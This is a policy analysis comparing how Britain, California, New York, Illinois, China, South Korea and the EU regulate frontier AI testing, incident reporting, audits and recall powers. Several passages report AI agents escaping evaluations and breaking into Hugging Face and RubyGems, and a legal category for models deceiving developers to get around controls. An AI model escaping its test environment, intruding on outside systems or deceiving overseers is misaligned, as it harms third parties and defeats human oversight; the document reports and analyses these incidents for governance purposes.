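Even where a statute could not secure access to a model, it could require any developer with British customers to tell AISI that it was withholding a more capable model and explain why. In September MPs had to piece this information together from newspapers and a letter. A company might reply that American law prevented it from answering, but ministers would then at least know that a foreign government, not the company, had made the decision.

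Putting AISI on a "statutory footing", which means setting it up by Act of Parliament, would not necessarily give it a right of access. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, drafted a bill to do this because a future British government could repurpose or close AISI overnight. The bill would have made AISI independent and given it the functions of testing models and advising ministers and Parliament. As Tarassenko described it to the Lords, the bill did not include a power to demand models. The government's earlier plan for a statutory footing aimed to strengthen AISI's *voluntary* work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

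Narayan has proposed a different way to secure what Britain needs, by making the country harder to leave out. At the July hearing the minister described a "ladder" of leverage. Britain would first buy enough of what it can't make, such as advanced chips, then spread its purchases across more suppliers and build its own technology in a few chosen areas. One of those areas is trust and safety, where AISI is Britain's best asset. AISI's skill did not get it access to Mythos 5.1 in September, which weakens the case for relying on that skill as leverage. But if the Telegraph is right about the lobbying, Britain had enough influence to fix a wider problem within about three weeks.

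### From a promised bill to international principles

The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding regulation for the developers of the most powerful models. It repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. It told the Commons science committee that it agreed Britain needed AI-specific legislation and would shortly consult on proposals. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill, and in June peers were still asking when the consultation would start.

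By then ministers had settled on regulating AI "at the point of use", which means that existing regulators supervise AI in their own fields. The medicines regulator, for example, covers AI in medicines, and the financial regulators cover AI in banking. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark cited this policy and did not mention any powers for AISI, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. Baroness Lloyd defended the policy in the Lords in June 2026, saying that sector regulators understand the risks and markets in their fields. The government had written to 19 of them in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI.

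Regulating AI at the point of use is sensible for a tool that helps doctors read scans, but it fits frontier models badly, because a model that can help with a cyberattack is dangerous before any hospital or bank has used it, and no sector regulator is responsible for examining it at that stage. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, made this objection in the same debate and used Mythos as the example. Ministers usually say that "most" AI systems, or the "vast majority", should be regulated at the point of use, so frontier models could be an exception.

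The government sounded more open to legislation over the summer. On 8 July Narayan told MPs that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Andy Burnham became prime minister later that month and gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). In September the government refused to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). On 23 September Narayan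 (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any of them.

Two parliamentary committees have since asked for much more. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress for people whom AI systems harm, though people sometimes cite it as a call for control of frontier models. Byrne's committee dealt with pre-release testing directly in its November report, which listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a statutory power to access models. The report also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security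 Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

The government's reply to the human rights committee, published on 20 November, again stressed the role of existing regulators. The closest it comes to new law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In the October speech, Narayan promised amendments on AI-powered threats and the loss of control over AI systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and ensure that serious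 AI incidents can be properly reviewed.

Such amendments could help the government learn sooner that something had gone wrong but, as Narayan described them, they would not entitle AISI to see a model before release. Their reach will also depend on definitions the government has not yet published. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold Security, told the magazine that success would depend on which organisations the rules cover and what counts as "frontier" or an "incident". For example, a rule that applied only to British hospitals and power companies would not require an American developer to report that its model had escaped a test.

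The Liaison Committee, the group of Commons committee chairs that questions the prime minister, asked Burnham about an AI bill on 30 November. Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first and acknowledged that the cyber bill does not fully deal with AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has no timetable for an AI bill. It hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, though Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner.

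One of Burnham's four proposed principles is independent verification, which would let outside experts, possibly based inside the companies, check how developers manage risks (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Byrne asked whether the companies would agree to this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about its safety work. Burnham said that the principles had come partly from conversations with the companies, some of which were themselves worried about the pace of progress. For now, Britain is offering the companies AISI's help with independent evaluations (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but they can decline it.

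Parliament could pass a law on models sold in Britain without any other country's agreement. No British bill would have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because only the United States can compel an American company to share a model that it sells only to Americans. That is a good argument for putting international agreement first, but a weak reason to delay such a law. International agreement also depends on Washington. In September, Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

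## Laws that require developers to test, report or register

California, New York, Illinois, China and South Korea have passed the kind of law that Britain has put off. The laws differ most in whether they impose a duty on the developer or give a power to the state. Under a duty, the developer must do something, such as publish a safety policy, and a court can fine it for failing. A law can impose many such duties without giving any official the power to refuse a launch, so a developer may still be free to release a model that its own test reports describe as dangerous.

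### Three American state laws

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut down their models. A year later he signed SB 53, a compromise that focused on transparency instead of control, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

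All three states use the same thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its developer counts as "large" if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish a basic report and notify the state of serious incidents, but the penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers only large developers.

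A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do if so. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. These laws therefore cover the dangers that testing institutes look for, but each company chooses its own thresholds, and no state official tests the model. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside testers, but the company doesn't have to use them.

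By launch day, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models.

The main differences appear in a comparison by Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and in the laws themselves:

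| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
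| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it.

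### What New York took out

The original version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), passed that June and barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Officials could not block a launch on their own, but the attorney general could ask a judge for an injunction to stop one.

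Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In a memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, because the bill did not say what made a risk unreasonable. A developer would have had to guess before each launch and might have learned only in court that it had guessed wrong.

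The legislature removed the ban on unsafe releases instead of defining the term. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law, has no injunction clause, and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of what they were.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the law gives the office no ground for rejecting a statement because a model is dangerous. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and contains nothing about model safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office's power to add reporting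 requirements by rule is more useful, because New York could later ask for information that the statute does not mention.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first state to require large developers to undergo an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped a similar requirement from RAISE after months of negotiations and heavy influence from industry. New York must have dropped it early, because the bill that passed in June 2025 already lacked it.

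The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the documents on its own premises. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including its own framework. Like the auditors promised in the September accord, the auditor does not decide whether a model is safe to release.

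The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives the redacted copy, and if officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of good auditors, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits. Another problem is that auditors may depend on developers for work. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel soft pressure to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

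### China and South Korea

China gives officials a say before a service launches. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and have no compute or revenue threshold. Article 17 requires a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice this covers most public chatbots, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), treats registration as a condition of launch. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the breach is serious.

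The assessment is mostly about content. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks, including outputs that violate "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of privacy or intellectual property. The provider checks samples of its training data, asks the model a large set of test questions, and confirms that it refuses the ones it should. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that CAC officials were also questioning models directly, often on politically sensitive subjects. The separate AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025, does cover loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding.

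South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of very powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as the American states do, and adds criteria for how advanced and how risky the system is. These duties have no separate revenue threshold. The Act covers safety in general terms and does not define catastrophic risk as the American laws do, so the ministry will largely determine what counts as an adequate assessment.

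The ministry reviews the developer's account of its own work and does not routinely test the model. If it suspects a violation, it can demand documents, inspect the company's offices and order the company to stop or correct the violation. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### A biological finding a week before launch

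Suppose a large developer tests its new model a week before launch and finds that it gives serious help with making a biological weapon. Suppose also that all five laws are fully in force and apply to the launch.

In California, a developer does not have to report a dangerous test result. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident", and a bad test result is not one of them. Three involve actual harm: someone gets hold of the model's weights and death or injury results, the developer loses control of the model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk comes true. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law's 24-hour reporting rule applies only to these four kinds of incident.

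The developer does have to follow its own framework. If it has committed in the framework to certain safeguards for a model with this ability, launching without them is a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer may change the framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. It could therefore loosen the rule on the day of the finding, launch a week later, and publish the change and its reasons more than three weeks after that. It would still have to publish a summary of the test and its result by launch day, though it could redact details to protect public safety, and it could not make false or misleading statements about the risk.

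SB 53 does not let any official forbid the launch. An employee who works on these risks could warn the attorney general, and the law would protect them from retaliation. The attorney general could then ask a court to intervene under some more general law, but would have only days to prepare a case. Someone at the developer is the most likely person to stop the launch. Companies do sometimes hold back. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it had paused some internal work on its Astra model after the model reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

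The result would be the same in New York and Illinois, because their definitions of an incident match California's on this point. The shorter 72-hour deadline would make no difference, since there would be no incident to report. In Illinois, an auditor might discover that the developer had ignored its framework, but perhaps not until the following year. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general seek an injunction, but it required the developer only to record its test results, not to send them to the state before launch, so the attorney general might have learned of them too late.

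Chinese officials could keep a dangerous AI service off the market by withholding registration, but they would have difficulty finding out that it was dangerous. The required tests do not measure how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so a developer could pass them without anyone assessing that risk. The Interim Measures do not cover a company that releases a model only abroad and offers no service to the Chinese public.

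In South Korea, the developer would have to assess the danger, reduce it and report both steps to the ministry, but it would not need the ministry's approval to launch. If the developer did nothing about the danger, the ministry could find a violation and order it to stop. It is unclear whether such an order could block a launch outright. A $20,000 fine would not deter a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training the model.

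The European Union, by contrast, has a law under which the Commission can restrict or recall a model.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 was first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that around 700 agents took part. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Under the law, an autonomous cyberattack counts as harm from a catastrophic risk only if it reaches a threshold for casualties or damage, and this attack fell far short of it.

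The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the public learned of the attack because OpenAI disclosed it, and that the similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. New York's original bill might have covered these incidents, because it applied when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

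On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's consumer protection and public nuisance laws. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that it was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices challenged in the suit. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

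If Bonta wins, a judge could supervise how OpenAI tests its models, which is more control than SB 53 gives anyone. But the case began four months after the attack. Bonta's office had served an investigative subpoena in September and was still complaining in November that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Litigation this slow can't do much about an imminent launch, though it can change what a company does the following year.

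No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. South Korea promised an initial period without fines, which has not ended. China has been the most active in enforcement. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign, though this mostly concerned unregistered services and harmful content.

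California may soon go further. In September Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. In November he published recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the legislature would first have to create the shutdown power.

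### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can preempt state laws, or override them with a federal one. Developers often argue for this, saying a single national rule is easier to follow than 50 state ones. So far Congress has not done it. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in July 2025. That November, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed another attempt, through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*.

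President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

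In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state frontier safety laws for three years. In return, it would introduce federal requirements for reporting and independent verification, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). A federal law can be at least as strong as the state laws it displaces. For example, *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Trahan's office, counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

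California and New York can already let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The states have hardly any power over releases now, so a federal override would take little away. It would have more effect on California's proposed shutdown power, which a three-year suspension could block before anyone had used it.

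## The European Union's powers to evaluate, restrict and recall models

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to letting officials stop a release than the three American state laws, none of which gives them that power. The European Commission, working mostly through its AI Office, can demand access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and tell a developer to take the model off the European market or face a large fine.

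The AI Act does not generally require developers to get approval before releasing a model. A developer must notify the Commission of its most powerful models and control their risks, but it can release them without waiting for anyone else to test them.

### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the Act's term for frontier models. A model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The American states and South Korea set their thresholds ten times higher. The Act has no revenue threshold, so it can cover a small company with a powerful model. The Commission can change the compute threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, according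 to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission will probably need both powers, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training.

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to things like public health and security (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). The Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

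The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model months before launch. But the notice doesn't start a waiting period, so the developer can keep training the model and preparing its release.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in 2026, postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and later, but did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

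### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Under Article 55, the developer of a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and attack.

The developer does the testing or arranges it. Nothing in Article 55 requires it to give a government institute the model first.

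These duties are short and general, so the EU had independent experts write a Code of Practice on how to meet them, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Signatories promise to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. They also promise to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards around the time the model launches.

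Meta has the same legal duties as the others, but a company outside the Code must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means" (*Article 55*), and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. Signing also has a modest benefit, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### From an alert to a fine

The Commission publishes the AI Act article by article, as in force and amended to July 2026. Articles 90 to 94 set out the Commission's enforcement powers, and Article 101 covers fines.

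| Step | Who decides | On what grounds | How fast | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group | No deadline | Probably not, since an alert binds nobody |
| Demand for documents (Article 91) | The Commission | It needs the information to check compliance | Each request sets a deadline | Yes, if the Commission acts by formal decision or imposes a fine |
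| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting national governments; the Commission demands access | The documents are not enough, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Each request sets a deadline for access, but the testing has no time limit | Yes, for a decision demanding access |
| Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; mitigation also requires a worrying evaluation | No deadline, but the developer normally has at least 10 working days to respond first | Very probably |
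| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, or refusal to cooperate | After preliminary findings and a hearing | Yes, and the court can change the amount |

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the members, or 31 people when every seat is full (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). Under Article 90 they must also set out the facts and their reasons. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to, and it can also use them without an alert. The panel can't demand anything from a developer itself, so it has to ask the Commission to request any information it needs.

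Article 91 covers the documents that developers must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", an informal exchange with the developer, before requesting this material, demanding access to a model or asking for a measure. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes similar "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where they are not enough.

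The Commission can compel developers to give it access to their models, a power that AISI and CAISI lack. Under Article 92, it can demand access to a model, including its source code, through an API (a connection that lets software query the model) or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A further regulation on evaluation procedures took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft allowed the Commission to demand model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. A developer could not meet such a demand by providing only the public version of the model.

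The Commission does not have to take the steps in order, so it can investigate a systemic risk under Article 92 without first demanding documents. Under Article 93, it may ask for mitigation measures only where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, but the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition. Read literally, Article 93 requires less evidence for a recall than for a mitigation measure such as a better filter. A court would probably not let the Commission rely on that reading for long, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate. In practice, if a developer contests a recall, the Commission will need evidence about as strong as an evaluation would give.

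A developer can also offer its own safeguards during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them legally binding. The result could resemble a conditional release, except that the model would already be on the market. This would let the Commission avoid a long dispute and let the developer keep selling the model.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that developers get their procedural rights from an existing EU regulation on product safety checks. Under that regulation, the authority must give its reasons and hear the company before acting, allowing at least 10 working days for a response. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the company afterwards. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* states that the EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. A court challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, but the judges can order a suspension.

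Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that ignores the request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The higher figures in some press reports, up to 7%, apply to other breaches of the Act. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. But a developer could pay the fine and keep the model running, and the Commission can't switch off a model that runs on servers in the United States.

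### A model that is dangerous on its first day

Suppose again that a developer finds, a week before launch, that its new model gives serious help with making a biological weapon. Article 55 requires the developer to reduce the risk, so launching without safeguards would be a breach. The developer would already have notified the Commission of the model, but the Commission might not know about the finding. If it found out, it could demand documents or access, but the developer could still launch while the Commission waited.

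Once the model was on the market, the Commission could cite urgency to skip the 10 days and request a restriction immediately. It would need evidence, which on the first day could come only from the developer, an insider, or outsiders who had used the model for a few hours. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel that the AI Office has opened for insiders, which may be the Office's best chance of hearing about such a finding in time.

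A cooperative developer could block European users within hours. If a developer refused, the Commission could only fine it, and would first have to issue preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, which is likely to take months. A restriction would also apply only to the EU market, so somebody elsewhere could still use the model, including to plan an attack in Europe.

The Act works better against a danger that develops slowly, or one the developer expects the Commission to find. The prospect of a large fine gives a company a reason to test properly and hold back a model it can't make safe. The strength of that reason depends on whether companies believe the Commission would impose the fine.

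### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

So far the AI Office has mostly used its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after launch. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. This second set was mainly copyright enforcement, so the figure of 30 that news reports often cite is a poor measure of action on safety. The news site Arab48 reported that the recipients included Chinese companies.

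The first requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, the Act lets a company ignore a simple request, but it has no such exception for general-purpose models. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' attacks on outside organisations in the summer before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced requests for information about the incidents. The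 AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

The scientific panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page mentions the meeting but no alert.

The reporting duty has already proved hard to apply. In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, but the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted. Specialists interpret the duty differently. Hennis (2026) doubted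 that the Act had required a report that OpenAI did file, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Herbosch (2026), a member of the scientific panel, argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. California's threshold is clearer, but the Hugging Face attack fell below it.

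By early December the Commission had announced no compulsory evaluation, fine, restriction or recall under these rules. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so this doesn't show that the Commission is unwilling to act. But it has political reasons to hesitate. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different law, and Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably influence enforcement for years.

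Staffing is the other constraint. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. In October, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, put the total at about 125. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was gaining another 38 people, but those posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. By comparison, Britain's AISI has over 100 technical staff.

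The Commission is also still building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, it will probably have to test on developers' own systems or hire outside experts. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers exist but the AI Office lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them quickly.

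### Access to the Mythos models

The EU got access to one of Anthropic's Mythos models through negotiation, months after its release. In May, Regnier said that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to concrete talks about access, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. Late that month, Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of access, and American restrictions on foreign users complicated the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

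The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that selected partners had received the model three months earlier. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Britain also lacked.

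ENISA has no part in enforcing Article 55. It specialises in cybersecurity, so its tests may reveal little about biological risks. The Commission has not said that the AI Office itself has tested any Mythos model. The Commission had no power to demand access to one until 2 August, and after that it continued to negotiate. It may have preferred negotiation, but it would also have had trouble formally demanding access to a model that its developer offered only to American organisations.

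### Models offered only abroad

The Act is a product law, and most of its duties depend on whether a developer has placed a model "on the market" in the EU. The Commission interprets this as making the model available there for the first time, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or another product. The number of customers does not seem to matter, so supplying a few European companies would probably be enough, though supplying only American companies would not.

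Mythos 5.1 therefore appears to have fallen outside the rules when Anthropic launched it in September for US organisations only. The Commission has some leverage, since Anthropic sells other models in Europe and the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. But Article 92 gives it access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the Commission would first have to establish that the Act covers a model nobody in Europe can buy. An EU official, speaking anonymously, acknowledged to AFP that problems getting access to American models could recur.

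### Open weights

The Act exempts some open-source models from its documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk has all the duties in Article 55, including the duty to reduce risks. This is stricter than the White House framework, which excludes open models.

Because nobody can reliably withdraw published weights, the duties that apply before release matter far more for these models than the power to recall.

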